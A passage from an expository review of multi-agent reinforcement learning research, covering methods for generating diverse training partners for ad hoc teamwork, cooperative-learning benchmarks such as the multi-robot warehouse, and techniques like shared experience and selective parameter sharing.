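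*The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tests whether language models have learned ad hoc teamwork as a by-product of their general training. The models have to adapt to one another through ordinary language, without shared training or an agreed way of communicating. Unlike LIAM and GPL, which choose from a fixed set of actions in a game they have played millions of times, a language model can receive a new task as a written description and ask its partner what it plans to do.

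## Experiments on choosing training partners

A learner becomes only as adaptable as its training partners require. If every robot it trains with keeps left in narrow corridors, the learner can succeed by always keeping left, without observing its partner. GPL and the other methods with learned models used training partners that were either hand-written or trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Neither approach ensures that the partners require different responses.

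In *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022) tried to generate training partners that require different best responses. Elliot Fosong, Ignacio Carlucho and Albrecht were at Edinburgh. Rahman had an Edinburgh scholarship but had moved to Texas by the time the work appeared in a journal in 2023.

Rahman and colleagues illustrate the problem with a learner and a partner who earn a reward by reaching the same landmark, A or B. Several training partners might walk to A by very different routes. A learner that always goes to A succeeds with all of them but fails with a new partner who goes to B. The best response to a partner is the policy that earns the highest expected return with that partner. Rahman and colleagues call the difference between two partners superficial if the same policy is a best response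 to both.

Earlier automatic methods could run into this problem because they used information theory to measure differences in behaviour. TrajeDi, by Andrei Lupu and colleagues, rewards a set of policies for producing different trajectories (sequences of states and actions). Any-Play, by Keane Lucas and Ross Allen, gives a bonus when a classifier can tell which policy produced an action. Both methods would give a high score to three policies that reach landmark A by different routes.

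### Best-Response Diversity

Best-Response Diversity (BRDiv) measures differences by their effect on returns. The method trains K pairs of policies, each made up of a partner and a best response to it. It then uses cross-play, which pairs agents that were not trained together and measures their joint return. The results fill a cross-play matrix C, in which Cᵢⱼ is the expected return when partner i plays with the best response to partner j. Matched pairs are on the diagonal and mismatched pairs are everywhere else. The method maximises

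BRDiv = Σᵢ Cᵢᵢ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Cᵢᵢ − Cᵢⱼ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Cᵢᵢ − Cⱼᵢ)

The first sum rewards pairs that work well together. The other two reward a gap between each matched pair and the mismatched pairs in its row and column. BRDiv therefore equals (2K − 1) times the total matched returns minus twice the total mismatched returns.

Two small examples with K = 2 show what the formula favours.

| | Set X, response 1 | Set X, response 2 | Set Y, response 1 | Set Y, response 2 |
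|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Partner 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Set X scores 3 × 20 − 2 × 20 = 20. Either response works with either partner, so the learner can ignore who it is playing with, and any variety in the partners' behaviour is useless for training. Set Y scores 3 × 20 − 2 × 0 = 60. A learner that always uses response 1 averages 5 if the two partners are equally common, so it must tell them apart to get close to 10.

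The training procedure adapts MAA2C, a standard algorithm for agents that learn together. Each partner and each best response has its own policy network.

1. The algorithm picks a matched pair and a mismatched pair at random and lets each pair play.
2. A shared network, the critic, learns to estimate the expected return of every combination of partner and response. These estimates fill the matrix.
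3. The algorithm compares what each pair earned over the next few steps, plus the critic's estimate of the rest, with the critic's original estimate. If a matched pair did better than expected, its actions become more probable. If a mismatched pair did better than expected, its actions become less probable.
4. The algorithm discards the data and starts again.

Because the objective is a weighted sum, the updates in step 3 have a weight of 2K − 1 for matched pairs and 2 for mismatched pairs. With four pairs, the weights are 7 and 2. The update for a mismatched pair changes both members, so the partner and the response both learn to do badly in that combination.

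Rahman and colleagues then used the generated partners to train a learner with PLASTIC Policy, an existing algorithm. Much like HBA, it infers which known partner an unfamiliar teammate resembles and plays the best response to that partner.

### Results with near-optimal partners

The experiments used three two-player tasks.

| | Task | Partners generated | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Reaching | Meet in the same corner of a 5 × 5 grid; two corners pay 1 and two pay 0.75 | 4 | 16 million |
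| Level-based foraging | Collect three items on a 6 × 6 grid, each of which needs both agents | 6 | 200 million |
| Simple Cooking | Chop a tomato, blend a carrot, put both on a plate and serve it; each stage pays 0.25 | 8 | 200 million |

Rahman and colleagues compared BRDiv with Any-Play, five settings of TrajeDi, and a version that trained the pairs independently with no reward for diversity. They ran each method five times. They then tested the learners with partners not used in their training. Some of these partners were hand-written, and others were generated by the competing methods or by other runs of the same method.

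In Cooperative Reaching and foraging, learners trained with BRDiv's partners earned significantly higher returns overall than learners trained with the other methods' partners, with both kinds of test partner. Their results also varied less from run to run. The other methods sometimes found a good set of partners by chance, but sometimes produced several that went to the same corner. Across the training sets, the BRDiv score correlated with the learner's return from hand-written partners at 0.77 in Cooperative Reaching and 0.80 in foraging. This supports the idea that the differences that matter are those in the best response, at least in these two tasks. However, the tasks suited the method, because the researchers generated exactly four partners for the four corners in Cooperative Reaching and six for the six orders in which three items can be collected in foraging. In most real tasks,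 a designer would not know how many conventions exist.

In Simple Cooking, BRDiv did worse than the alternatives when the learner was paired with hand-written partners, many of which could do only part of the job. BRDiv's own pairs finished the dish in 17 to 20 steps, while Any-Play's took 30 to 35 and some of TrajeDi's took more than 200. The slower partners put down an ingredient and picked it up again, or stopped working, so a learner trained with them had practice at finishing the dish alone. BRDiv was also no longer ahead in Cooperative Reaching with two partners that moved towards the learner or towards the corner nearest to it. The learner has to lead these partners, which it never has to do with a partner that has a fixed destination.

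The experiments therefore show an advantage only with near-optimal partners. Rahman and colleagues reply that very poor teammates are rare in practice, and that the 2010 challenge assumed a minimum level of competence. But they acknowledge that players in a pick-up soccer game range from amateurs to professionals, and that BRDiv cannot produce this variety because its first term favours skilled partners. They add that the number of training teams needed grows exponentially with team size, which makes the method computationally demanding for more than two players.

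### Conventions that BRDiv misses

BRDiv can overlook a useful convention even among skilled partners. Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023) began *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* by defining what an ideal set of training partners should teach. A coverage set contains a best response to every possible partner. It is a minimum coverage set if removing any policy would leave some partner without a best response. A learner that can carry out every policy in the set, and can work out which one it needs, can respond optimally to any partner. In Cooperative Reaching, the minimum coverage set has four policies, one for each corner. All three authors were at Texas, so the paper continues the Edinburgh work but is not an Edinburgh result.

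Their example of BRDiv's weakness is a version of Cooperative Reaching in which agents can earn something even when they go to different corners.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

With one partner for each corner, the matched returns total 36 and the mismatched ones 48. Without discounting, BRDiv is 7 × 36 − 2 × 48 = 156. If two partners go to A and two go to B, the matched returns total 40. The mismatched returns also total 40, because the duplicates work perfectly with each other's responses, so BRDiv is 7 × 40 − 2 × 40 = 200. The redundant set therefore scores higher, and the learner never practises meeting anyone at C or D. Rahman, Cui and Stone showed that changing the fixed weight on mismatched returns cannot solve this.

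Their algorithm, L-BRDiv, replaces the fixed weights with constraints. It maximises the total of the matched returns, provided that each matched return is higher than every other entry in its row and column by a small margin τ:

Cᵢᵢ ≥ Cᵢⱼ + τ and Cᵢᵢ ≥ Cⱼᵢ + τ for all i ≠ j

One partner per corner satisfies these constraints because 8 is greater than 6, while duplicBrate partners break them because 10 is not greater than 10. During training, each constraint has its own weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, which grows while the pair breaks the constraint and shrinks once the pair satisfies it.

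The researchers compared L-BRDiv with BRDiv and a similar method called LIPO in four two-player tasks, running each method four times. Learners trained with L-BRDiv's partners earned significantly higher returns with unfamiliar hand-written partners in three tasks. BRDiv did slightly better in the fourth, the original Cooperative Reaching, but the confidence intervals overlapped. L-BRDiv was the only method to find all four corners in the weighted version of that task. In foraging, it found five of the six collection orders in three runs and four in the other, again more than the other methods. These counts show why the returns improved, but researchers can make them only in tasks small enough to list the whole coverage set.

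### Partners that sabotage

A mismatched pair may score zero because the partners follow different conventions, like robots that pass on opposite sides, or because one of them has detected that it is not with its intended teammate and started to get in the way. BRDiv's formula rewards both cases equally. Its first term rules out partners that fail with everyone, but not partners that cooperate with one teammate and obstruct the rest.

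Brandon Cui and colleagues had already seen this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, where agents trained to be incompatible deliberately played unplayable cards. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), Lauffer, Shah and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, and Google DeepMind found a particularly clear case in Overcooked, a simulated kitchen for two cooks. They did not test BRDiv itself, but they tested adversarial diversity, which is closely related to it, and CoMeDi, which is intended to prevent sabotage. In a small layout called Cramped Room, matched pairs scored 240 and 220 under the two methods, and mismatched pairs scored about 1 and 2. Agents in the mismatched pairs stood in front of the plate dispenser so that their teammates could not finish a dish, which produced a gap in scores that looks like excellent diversity.

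This is bad for training because the learner gets almost no reward unless it happens to copy the intended teammate's actions, which is unlikely early in training.

Rahman, Cui and Stone chose to keep obstructive partners because a real stranger might behave the same way. This is a reasonable argument for preparing a learner to recognise obstruction, but a weaker one for using obstructive partners to teach cooperation. Using them this way also fits poorly with the assumption that teammates are competent and share the goal. The researchers list discouraging sabotage as future work, and in one of their test games they hid information about the partner to prevent sabotage.

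Lauffer and colleagues instead require every generated policy to be rational, meaning a best response to at least one possible teammate. Keeping right in a corridor qualifies because it is the best response to another robot that keeps right, but blocking the corridor for everyone is not a best response to any teammate. To enforce this condition, they give each agent a training teammate called a manipulator, which they discard after training. The agent learns only to earn more reward with its manipulator, while the manipulator changes its own behaviour to steer the agent towards a policy that is incompatible with the other agents in the set.

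With this method, both matched and mismatched pairs in Cramped Room scored 240, which suggests that the layout has hardly any incompatible conventions and that the earlier "diversity" was almost all sabotage. The method can still find real incompatibilities. The researchers used it to look for weaknesses in an agent that scored 240 with a copy of itself, and found a teammate with which the agent scored 4.6. The agent always moved around the kitchen clockwise, and the teammate moved anticlockwise.

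### Generating partners as the learner improves

BRDiv and L-BRDiv finish generating partners before the learner starts training, so they cannot adapt the partners to the learner's weaknesses. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) combines partner generation and learner training. Most of its authors, including Rahman and Stone, were at Texas, and Albrecht was not an author.

ROTATE alternates between generating a partner that exposes a weakness in the current learner and training the learner with all the partners generated so far. It looks for weaknesses by measuring cooperative regret:

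regret = (partner's return with its best response) − (partner's return with the learner)

If a partner earns 10 with its best response and 3 with the learner, the regret is 7, so the learner has a lot to learn. If the partner earns nothing with anyone, the regret is zero. Choosing partners by regret is better than choosing those with low returns, but a partner can still increase regret by cooperating with its best response and obstructing the learner.

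Wang and colleagues first add λ times the partner's return with its best response to the objective. They proved that a partner that maximises this sum earns at least

λ/(λ + 1) · R_max + 1/(λ + 1) · R_min

with its best response. R_max is the highest return that any partner can earn with its best response, and R_min is the lowest that any partner can earn with the learner. If these are 10 and 0, λ = 1 guarantees a return of 5 and λ = 4 guarantees 8.

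This guarantee covers only games played from the start. For example, a robot chef might cook well but stop and block the kitchen for the rest of the game if anyone comes too close. Its best-response teammate keeps its distance, so the pair does well, but a learner that comes too close triggers the blockage. The rationality condition has the same gap, because a policy can be a best response to one teammate and still be destructive in situations that teammate never causes. ROTATE therefore also measures regret and competence from states that arise partway through games with the learner. Once the kitchen is blocked, even the best possible teammate cannot finish a dish, so stopping lowers the competence score and no longer increases regret.

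This idea was tested in a small game in which two players choose heads, tails or sabotage for up to five rounds. The team scores 1 if both choose heads or both choose tails, and 0 if they choose one of each. Sabotage scores −1 and ends the game. With an objective that measured regret only from the start of the game, the partner was almost certain to choose sabotage in more than a third of the 341 possible situations. With ROTATE, the probability of sabotage was close to zero in all of them.

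The main tests used foraging and five Overcooked layouts, with 9 to 13 unfamiliar partners in each. ROTATE had the highest average return in five of the six tasks. CoMeDi was the best of the other methods, and BRDiv did comparatively poorly, even though it had generated some of the test partners. The exception was a layout in which each cook can work alone, where training with partners that simply minimised the learner's return gave the best results.

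More cooperative training partners were not always better. In one Overcooked layout, the learner did best with unfamiliar partners when the weight on competence was moderate, while in foraging a higher weight kept helping. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that training each new partner from scratch takes a lot of computation, and that they have no theory to explain why learners do better after training with competent partners.

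### Comparisons under equal conditions

Researchers usually test a new method against older ones that they have tuned less carefully. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library and benchmark from Texas and Google, addresses this by giving competing methods the same amount of training and testing up to 140 combinations of settings for each method and task. It chooses the best settings using a separate group of partners, so that no method is tuned to the final test. This much tuning was previously too slow, but the new software cuts the time for a BRDiv run of 3 million steps from 44 minutes to under two.

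The benchmark covered two foraging grids, two Overcooked layouts and a small version of Hanabi. No method was best on every task. ROTATE, CoMeDi and Fictitious Co-Play were the strongest overall, and each came first in at least one task. Fictitious Co-Play is much simpler than BRDiv. It trains ordinary teams from different random starting points and saves copies at several stages of training, so the learner practises with both weak and skilled partners. BRDiv's partners lack this range of skill. TrajeDi, which BRDiv had beaten in 2022, was also surprisingly competitive, and the researchers suggest that earlier comparisons may have controlled computation less strictly.

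The later tests therefore do not favour BRDiv, though they are not fully independent. Rahman helped to develop both BRDiv and ROTATE, and Caroline Wang, who led the work on ROTATE, is the corresponding author of *JaxAHT*. These connections are a reason for some caution about ROTATE's high ranking, but they do not explain why Fictitious Co-Play did so well, since neither group invented it.

Different versions of BRDiv also make its results harder to compare. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) uses BRDiv to generate groups of ten partners, with a weight of 2 on each partner's matched return and 0.5 on each of its nine mismatched returns. A partner that gets a return of 10 with everyone would score 2 × 10 − 9 × 0.5 × 10 = −25, less than a partner that gets 0 with everyone. The original formula uses weights of 19 and 2, so the same partner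 would score 190 − 180 = 10. The newer version favours incompatible partners much more strongly, so its results may be weak evidence of how the original performs.

*JaxAHT* also casts doubt on how BRDiv and several later methods estimate the best response to a partner. Learners trained with varied partners sometimes scored higher with a particular test partner than a policy trained only to be its best response. Some partners are hard to learn with from scratch, and experience with others helps. An estimated best response may be far from the best, in which case any matrix or regret score that relies on it will also be wrong. The researchers suggest starting from an already capable cooperative agent when estimating best responses.

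The benchmark also shows when modelling varied partners is worthwhile. *JaxAHT* compared LIAM and a related method, MeLIBA, with PPO, which has no separate partner model. All three performed about equally well on the foraging grids. The two modelling methods did markedly worse than PPO in Hanabi, but MeLIBA clearly beat PPO in the Overcooked layouts. The researchers attribute this to the kitchens' distinct roles, such as carrying onions or delivering dishes, which make the right response depend heavily on what the partner is doing. *Assistax* (2025), a benchmark for simulated care robots, extends tests with unseen partners to physical assistance.

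## Comparisons of algorithms for agents that train together

Ad hoc teamwork deals with cases where agents cannot train together. A company that owns every robot in a warehouse has an easier problem, because its robots can train together in simulation for millions of steps before they start work. It still has to choose a learning algorithm. By 2020 researchers had proposed many, but they had no agreed tasks or measures for comparing them. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's 2012 comparison covered only older algorithms without neural networks, in games with a single payoff table.

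*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020; final version 2021) compared nine algorithms on 25 tasks. All four researchers were at Edinburgh.

### Three ways to train a team

In independent learning, the simplest approach, each agent runs a single-agent algorithm and treats the others as part of the environment. The study included three independent learners. IQL learns the value of each action, while IA2C and IPPO are actor-critic methods, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates the expected return.

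The other six algorithms use centralised training with decentralised execution, meaning that training uses information from all agents, but each trained policy uses only its own agent's observations. In centralised policy gradient methods, only the critic receives the information from all agents. MAA2C and MAPPO are IA2C and IPPO with such a critic, so comparing the algorithms in each pair tests how much the extra information helps. The critics in MADDPG and COMA also receive the agents' actions. COMA compares the value of an agent's action with the average value of the actions it could have taken, keeping its teammates' actions fixed.

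Value decomposition methods estimate the return of a joint action and split it into one value per agent. VDN uses a plain sum, Q(a₁, a₂) = Q₁(a₁) + Q₂(a₂), so each agent can pick its own highest-valued action without searching through combinations. QMIX replaces the sum with a small network that can represent more complicated interactions, but the agents' individual best choices must still form the best joint action.

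The tasks were six two-player games with a payoff table, four navigation and pursuit tasks in a simple particle world, five battles from StarCraft II, seven foraging tasks and three warehouse tasks. All agents received the same reward, so their interests never conflicted. For each environment, the researchers tuned every algorithm on one task, with three training runs for each combination of settings, and used the best settings for the other tasks. They then ran each algorithm five times per task. Outside the payoff-table games, they tested each team for 100 episodes at each of 41 points during training. They reported the highest average return at any point and the average over all points. The final runs took 138,916 processor hours, or almost 16 years on a single processor.

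### The warehouse and the results

The group built the multi-robot warehouse, RWARE, to test learning when rewards are rare. It simulates, in much simplified form, the commercial warehouses that the group studied with its industrial partner. Robots on a grid can turn, move forward, and load or unload a shelf. The warehouse always has a list of requested shelves, by default one per robot. A robot must find a requested shelf, carry it to a workstation and return it to an empty storage place before it can fetch another. Each robot observes only the 3 × 3 square around it. An empty robot can drive under the shelves, but a loaded one must use the corridors, where robots can block each other. Robots receive a reward of 1 for a delivery and nothing for the steps leading up to it, so a robot that starts by acting at random hardly ever receives a reward to learn from.

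The table gives the highest average returns in four of the 25 tasks. A foraging return of 1 means that the team collected everything.

| | Foraging, 8 × 8, two agents | Foraging, 15 × 15, four agents | StarCraft battle, ten agents (share won) | Warehouse, smallest size, four robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| IA2C | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 26.34 |
| IPPO | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 31.82 |
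| MADDPG | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| COMA | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 1.16 |
| MAA2C | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 32.50 |
| MAPPO | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 49.42 |
| VDN | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| QMIX | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.30 |

Independent learners often did well. IA2C almost matched MAA2C in the larger foraging task, and IPPO almost matched it in the warehouse. The central critic helped most when each agent could see little and the team had to coordinate closely. With four robots in a warehouse about twice the size of the smallest one, MAPPO's return was 27.00 and IPPO's was 19.78. In the smallest warehouse, where two robots rarely got in each other's way, the returns were 21.16 and 20.22.

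IQL was much less reliable than the other two independent learners, IA2C and IPPO. It reuses stored experience, so it partly learns from how its teammates behaved before they improved, while IA2C and IPPO learn only from current behaviour. Non-stationarity therefore affects some independent learners more seriously than others.

Five of the nine algorithms learned almost nothing in the warehouse. Papoudakis and colleagues concluded that value decomposition needs fairly frequent rewards, because an algorithm cannot learn how to divide a return that is nearly always zero. However, the algorithms that reuse old experience trained there for 4 million steps, while the others trained for 40 million. The researchers considered this fair because reusing data makes each step count for more. But four of the five algorithms that failed were in the group with less training, so the results cannot fully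 separate the effect of the method from the effect of the amount of training. The fifth, COMA, failed with the full 40 million steps.

The researchers released their software as EPyMARL, an extension of the PyMARL library. It added five algorithms to PyMARL's four and let users change several settings that had been hidden. The most important was parameter sharing, the use of one neural network for several agents, which PyMARL had always used. Sharing made a large difference in some tasks. In the StarCraft battle in the table, MAPPO's win rate fell from 0.73 to zero when each agent had its own network, and QMIX's fell from 0.89 to 0.23. Two papers that compare "MAPPO" with a new method can therefore reach opposite conclusions if only one uses parameter sharing.

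### How the findings have held up

The closest follow-up is *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), by Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, who are based mainly in Greece. It extended EPyMARL and compared 11 algorithms on fully cooperative tasks, including harder versions of foraging and the warehouse. Four of the algorithms had been in the Edinburgh study.

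MAA2C and MAPPO were again among the most consistent algorithms. In a 20 × 20 foraging task with five agents, MAA2C collected 78% of the food by value, MAPPO 57% and QMIX 1%. Newer methods that reward agents for exploring mostly did worse than these standard algorithms, although they had produced excellent results in StarCraft. One of them, EMC, took an average of 19 days to train on a warehouse task, compared with nine hours for MAA2C. It delivered nothing in the four-robot version.

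MAPPO no longer leads in the warehouse. With four robots and half the usual number of requests, its return was 17.1, while three newer algorithms scored between 24 and 28. The claim about value decomposition also needs qualifying. QMIX scored 0.94 in one foraging task with sparse rewards, and QPLEX, a newer method of the same kind, scored 11.7 in the four-robot warehouse, though with large differences between runs. Papadopoulos and colleagues gave all algorithms the same number of steps, so QMIX trained for 40 million steps in the warehouse, ten times as many as in the Edinburgh study. It still scored zero, so its earlier failure does not seem to be due to too little training.

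Papadopoulos and colleagues did not include any independent learners, so their results do not test the Edinburgh study's most surprising finding.

They argue that researchers may have overfitted their algorithms to a few popular environments, especially StarCraft, where the opponents are bots with fixed behaviour. The Edinburgh results also show that some tasks are too easy to reveal which of the leading algorithms is better. Six of the nine algorithms had perfect scores in the smallest foraging task, and four won every game in one StarCraft battle.

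Tuning is a weakness of both studies. The Edinburgh researchers tried roughly the same number of settings for each algorithm but tuned on only one task per environment. Papadopoulos and colleagues mostly used default settings or those from the original papers, because tuning made no significant difference in their preliminary tests. The newer exploration methods could still be at a disadvantage, since their designers chose those settings for other games. Papadopoulos and colleagues also criticise papers that leave out training times, because a small gain may not justify fifty times as much computing.

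Researchers still use the Edinburgh environments. *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025) tests its method on foraging, the warehouse and the particle world. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) uses the particle world alongside newer simulators, and adds a task in which agents must coordinate in a narrow passage. The papers average results over six and five training runs respectively, so the usual number of runs has hardly changed since 2020.

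### The records behind a score

A score also depends on how researchers calculate it. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) examined this in *Rollout Cards*, for software for agents built on language models. The work was not done at Edinburgh, as Charlie Masters was at DeepFlow, and Ziyuan Liu and Albrecht were at Nanyang Technological University.

An audit of 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating such agents found that none reported the number of failed or skipped runs next to the main score. An agent that completes 60 of 100 tasks, fails 20 and crashes on 20 has a success rate of 60% if crashes count as failures and 75% if the software drops them. The audit also found 37 cases in which two programs could give different success rates, costs or timings for the same or closely matched evidence. For example, one language model scored 63.7 on a test of general knowledge with one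 evaluation program and 48.8 with another.

Masters and colleagues propose publishing a "rollout card" with each result. The card contains the full record of every episode (a rollout), including the agent's actions, the environment's responses, timings and failures. It also states the rule used to score these records and lists what the rule left out. Other researchers can then apply a different rule without running the agents again. When Masters and colleagues rescored existing records, changing only the rule moved scores by up to 20.9 percentage points and sometimes changed which model ranked first.

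The audit did not cover the software for the Edinburgh benchmark, but the same issue arises there. In the larger foraging task, MAA2C has a higher maximum return during training than IA2C (0.95 against 0.93), but a lower average return over all of training (0.44 against 0.49). Both differences are within the margin of error, so a paper could rank either algorithm first.

### Poor exploration

In the benchmark, many algorithms fail when rewards are rare. Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020) addressed this in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by letting agents learn from one another's experience. If one of four robots happens to deliver a shelf, all four can learn from it.

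Their algorithm, SEAC, gives every agent its own actor and critic. Agent i minimises the loss

Lᵢ = −Aᵢ · log πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ) − λ Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ · log πᵢ(aₖ | oₖ)

wₖ = πᵢ(aₖ | oₖ) / πₖ(aₖ | oₖ)

Here oₖ and aₖ are agent k's observation and action, and the sum runs over the other agents. The advantage A is r + γV(o′) − V(o), which measures how much better an action turned out than agent i's critic V predicted. The first term is ordinary actor-critic learning, which makes actions with a positive advantage more probable. The second does the same with the other agents' experience. The researchers set λ, the weight on this experience, to 1.

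The importance weight wₖ corrects for differences between the agents' policies. Suppose robot 2 loads a shelf with probability 0.5, and robot 1 would do so in the same situation with probability 0.2. Robot 2 produces examples of loading more often than robot 1 would, so robot 1 gives each one a weight of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. Very large weights would make learning unstable, but most weights in the experiments stayed between 0.5 and 1.5.

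Christianos and his co-authors tested SEAC on ten tasks with sparse rewards, with five training runs each. Two of the comparison methods isolate the effect of sharing experience. In one, agents learn independently with the same actor-critic algorithm. In the other, all agents use a single policy trained on everyone's experience. The table gives final returns on four tasks.

| | Independent | Single policy | SEAC | QMIX | MADDPG |
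|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | −0.04 | −0.04 | 1.93 | 0.05 | 2.04 |
| Foraging, 15 × 15, three agents | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Foraging, 8 × 8, both agents needed for each item | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Warehouse, 10 × 20, four robots | 13.75 | 9.53 | 23.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

SEAC learned in up to 70% fewer steps than the alternatives and added only about 3% to the running time. The researchers tuned the settings for independent learning and reused them for SEAC, so better tuning does not explain its lead over the independent agents. SEAC did not solve every task. In a StarCraft battle with a reward only at the end, its agents learned to run away instead of fighting.

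Christianos and colleagues attribute part of the gain to agents learning at the same pace. When agents learn independently, one usually improves first. In the warehouse, it then makes most of the deliveries, which leaves the others with even fewer rewards to learn from. SEAC's agents improve together. Agents that share a single policy do too, but they all behave alike, which limits how well they can coordinate. SEAC assumes that all agents have the same kinds of observations and actions and that what helps one will help another, which is reasonable for identical warehouse robots but not for a drone and a forklift.

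### Agents that need different skills

A single network for the whole team can fail when agents need to learn different things. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021) gave the example of a restaurant run by robots, where cooks can usefully share what they learn about chopping vegetables, but a waiter has little use for it. The usual solution is to add each agent's identity number to the network's input, so that the network can in principle learn a different behaviour for each agent. Christianos and colleagues found that training the network for one agent still interfered with what it had learned for another, and that making the network several times larger did not help.

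Their method, SePS, groups the agents before reinforcement learning begins.

1. All agents act at random for a while and record what happens.
2. An encoder turns each agent's identity number into an embedding. A decoder receives this embedding with the agent's current observation and action, and predicts its next observation and reward.
3. The embedding can carry information only about the agent itself, so agents with similar abilities and goals end up with similar embeddings.
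4. A standard clustering algorithm sorts the embeddings into groups, and the agents in each group share a network.

The researchers tested SePS with up to 200 agents. In one task, agents had to reach landmarks of their own colour, which they could not see. In a version of the warehouse, each robot could deliver only shelves of one colour. The table gives the highest total returns; values closer to zero are better in the landmark tasks.

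| | Separate networks | One network | One network with identity numbers | SePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks, 30 agents, five colours | −401 | −1,438 | −547 | −372 |
| Landmarks, 200 agents, four colours | not feasible | −6,825 | −4,086 | −2,523 |
| Warehouse, 16 robots, two colours | 0.33 | 1.03 | 21.30 | 32.27 |
| StarCraft battle, ten units of three kinds | 72 | 129 | 168 | 179 |

Separate networks almost matched SePS in the smaller landmark task, where rewards are frequent, but failed in the warehouse, where rewards are rare and each robot had to find them by itself. With 30 agents, SePS trained in little more than half the time that separate networks took. SePS grouped the agents as a person who knew the tasks would have. When the researchers set the number of groups by hand, too many did little harm but too few lowered returns.

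SePS can separate agents only if they differ in their rewards or in how the world responds to them. If two identical robots should take different roles, such as guarding different doors, SePS will put them in the same group. Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024) studied a more flexible approach in *HyperMARL*. Kale-ab Tessera and Amos Storkey were at Edinburgh, Rahman was at Texas and Albrecht was at DeepFlow.

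The researchers first used two simple games to show the trade-off. One rewards agents for choosing different actions and the other for choosing the same action. With 16 agents, using a separate network for each agent scored 0.64 in the first game and 0.07 in the second. A single shared network scored 0.06 and 1.00, and adding identity numbers to its input changed these scores to 0.13 and 0.55. The network with identity numbers did better in the first game when the researchers removed its observations. With both inputs, a change that improved one agent's behaviour tended to worsen another's, whereas with identity numbers alone, the agents' updates hardly affected one another.

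Most tasks require observations, so HyperMARL instead separates them from agent identity. A hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network, takes only an agent's identity as input and produces the weights of that agent's policy. The policy takes only the observation as input. The gradient that trains the hypernetwork is the sum of Jᵢ · Zᵢ over all agents. Zᵢ averages the learning signal from agent i's own observations and rewards, and Jᵢ, which depends only on the agent's identity, converts that average into changes to the hypernetwork. Random variation in an agent's experience is therefore averaged out before it mixes with that of the other agents.

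Tessera and colleagues compared HyperMARL with six alternatives, including SePS, in 22 scenarios with two to 30 agents. In a task where four agents had to spread out, it matched separate networks, while a single network with identity numbers did poorly. In a simulation in which 17 agents control the joints of one humanoid body, it was the only method with a shared actor to learn stably. It roughly matched a single network in StarCraft-like battles, where agents should behave alike. The learned embeddings of agents with the same goal moved closer together, while those of agents with different goals stayed apart. Feeding the observations into the hypernetwork as well made results worse, which supports the explanation about interference. HyperMARL's main drawback is that it uses more parameters.

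The gain is mostly in versatility, since simpler methods often did as well in the tasks that suited them. These experiments also give some support to the finding about independent learners, because both IPPO and MAPPO found the best policy in the spreading task when each agent had its own network.

### Settling for a safe outcome

Agents that explore enough and have the right skills can still settle on an inferior outcome. The standard example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. If both hunt stag, each gets a reward of 4. A hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0, and one who hunts hare always gets 3.

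| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare | Partner chooses at random | Partner helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Both agents choose more or less at random when training begins, so hunting stag gives an average reward of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, while hunting hare gives 3. Each agent starts to hunt hare more often, which makes stag even less attractive to the other. Stag is the better choice only if the partner hunts it more than three-quarters of the time, so the agents end up hunting hare and get 3 each instead of the 4 they would get by both hunting stag.

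The Edinburgh benchmark included games of this kind. In the penalty game, both agents receive the payoff below, where k is zero or negative.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | k | 0 | 10 |
| Centre | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Bottom | 10 | 0 | k |

Against a partner choosing at random, Top and Bottom each earn (k + 10)/3 on average and Centre earns 2/3. Centre, the safe action, therefore looks better once k is below −8. The results fit this calculation. Over 25 rounds, all nine algorithms earned about 250, the maximum, when k was 0. When k was −25 or lower, all of them earned about 50, or 2 per round. Using a centralised critic or value decomposition did not help.

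Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht published Pareto Actor-Critic in 2023 to deal with this problem. During training, each agent values its actions by assuming that the others will respond with the actions that give the best result. Stag is then worth 4 and hare 3, so both agents learn to hunt stag. This requires estimates of the return for joint actions, which centralised training can provide.

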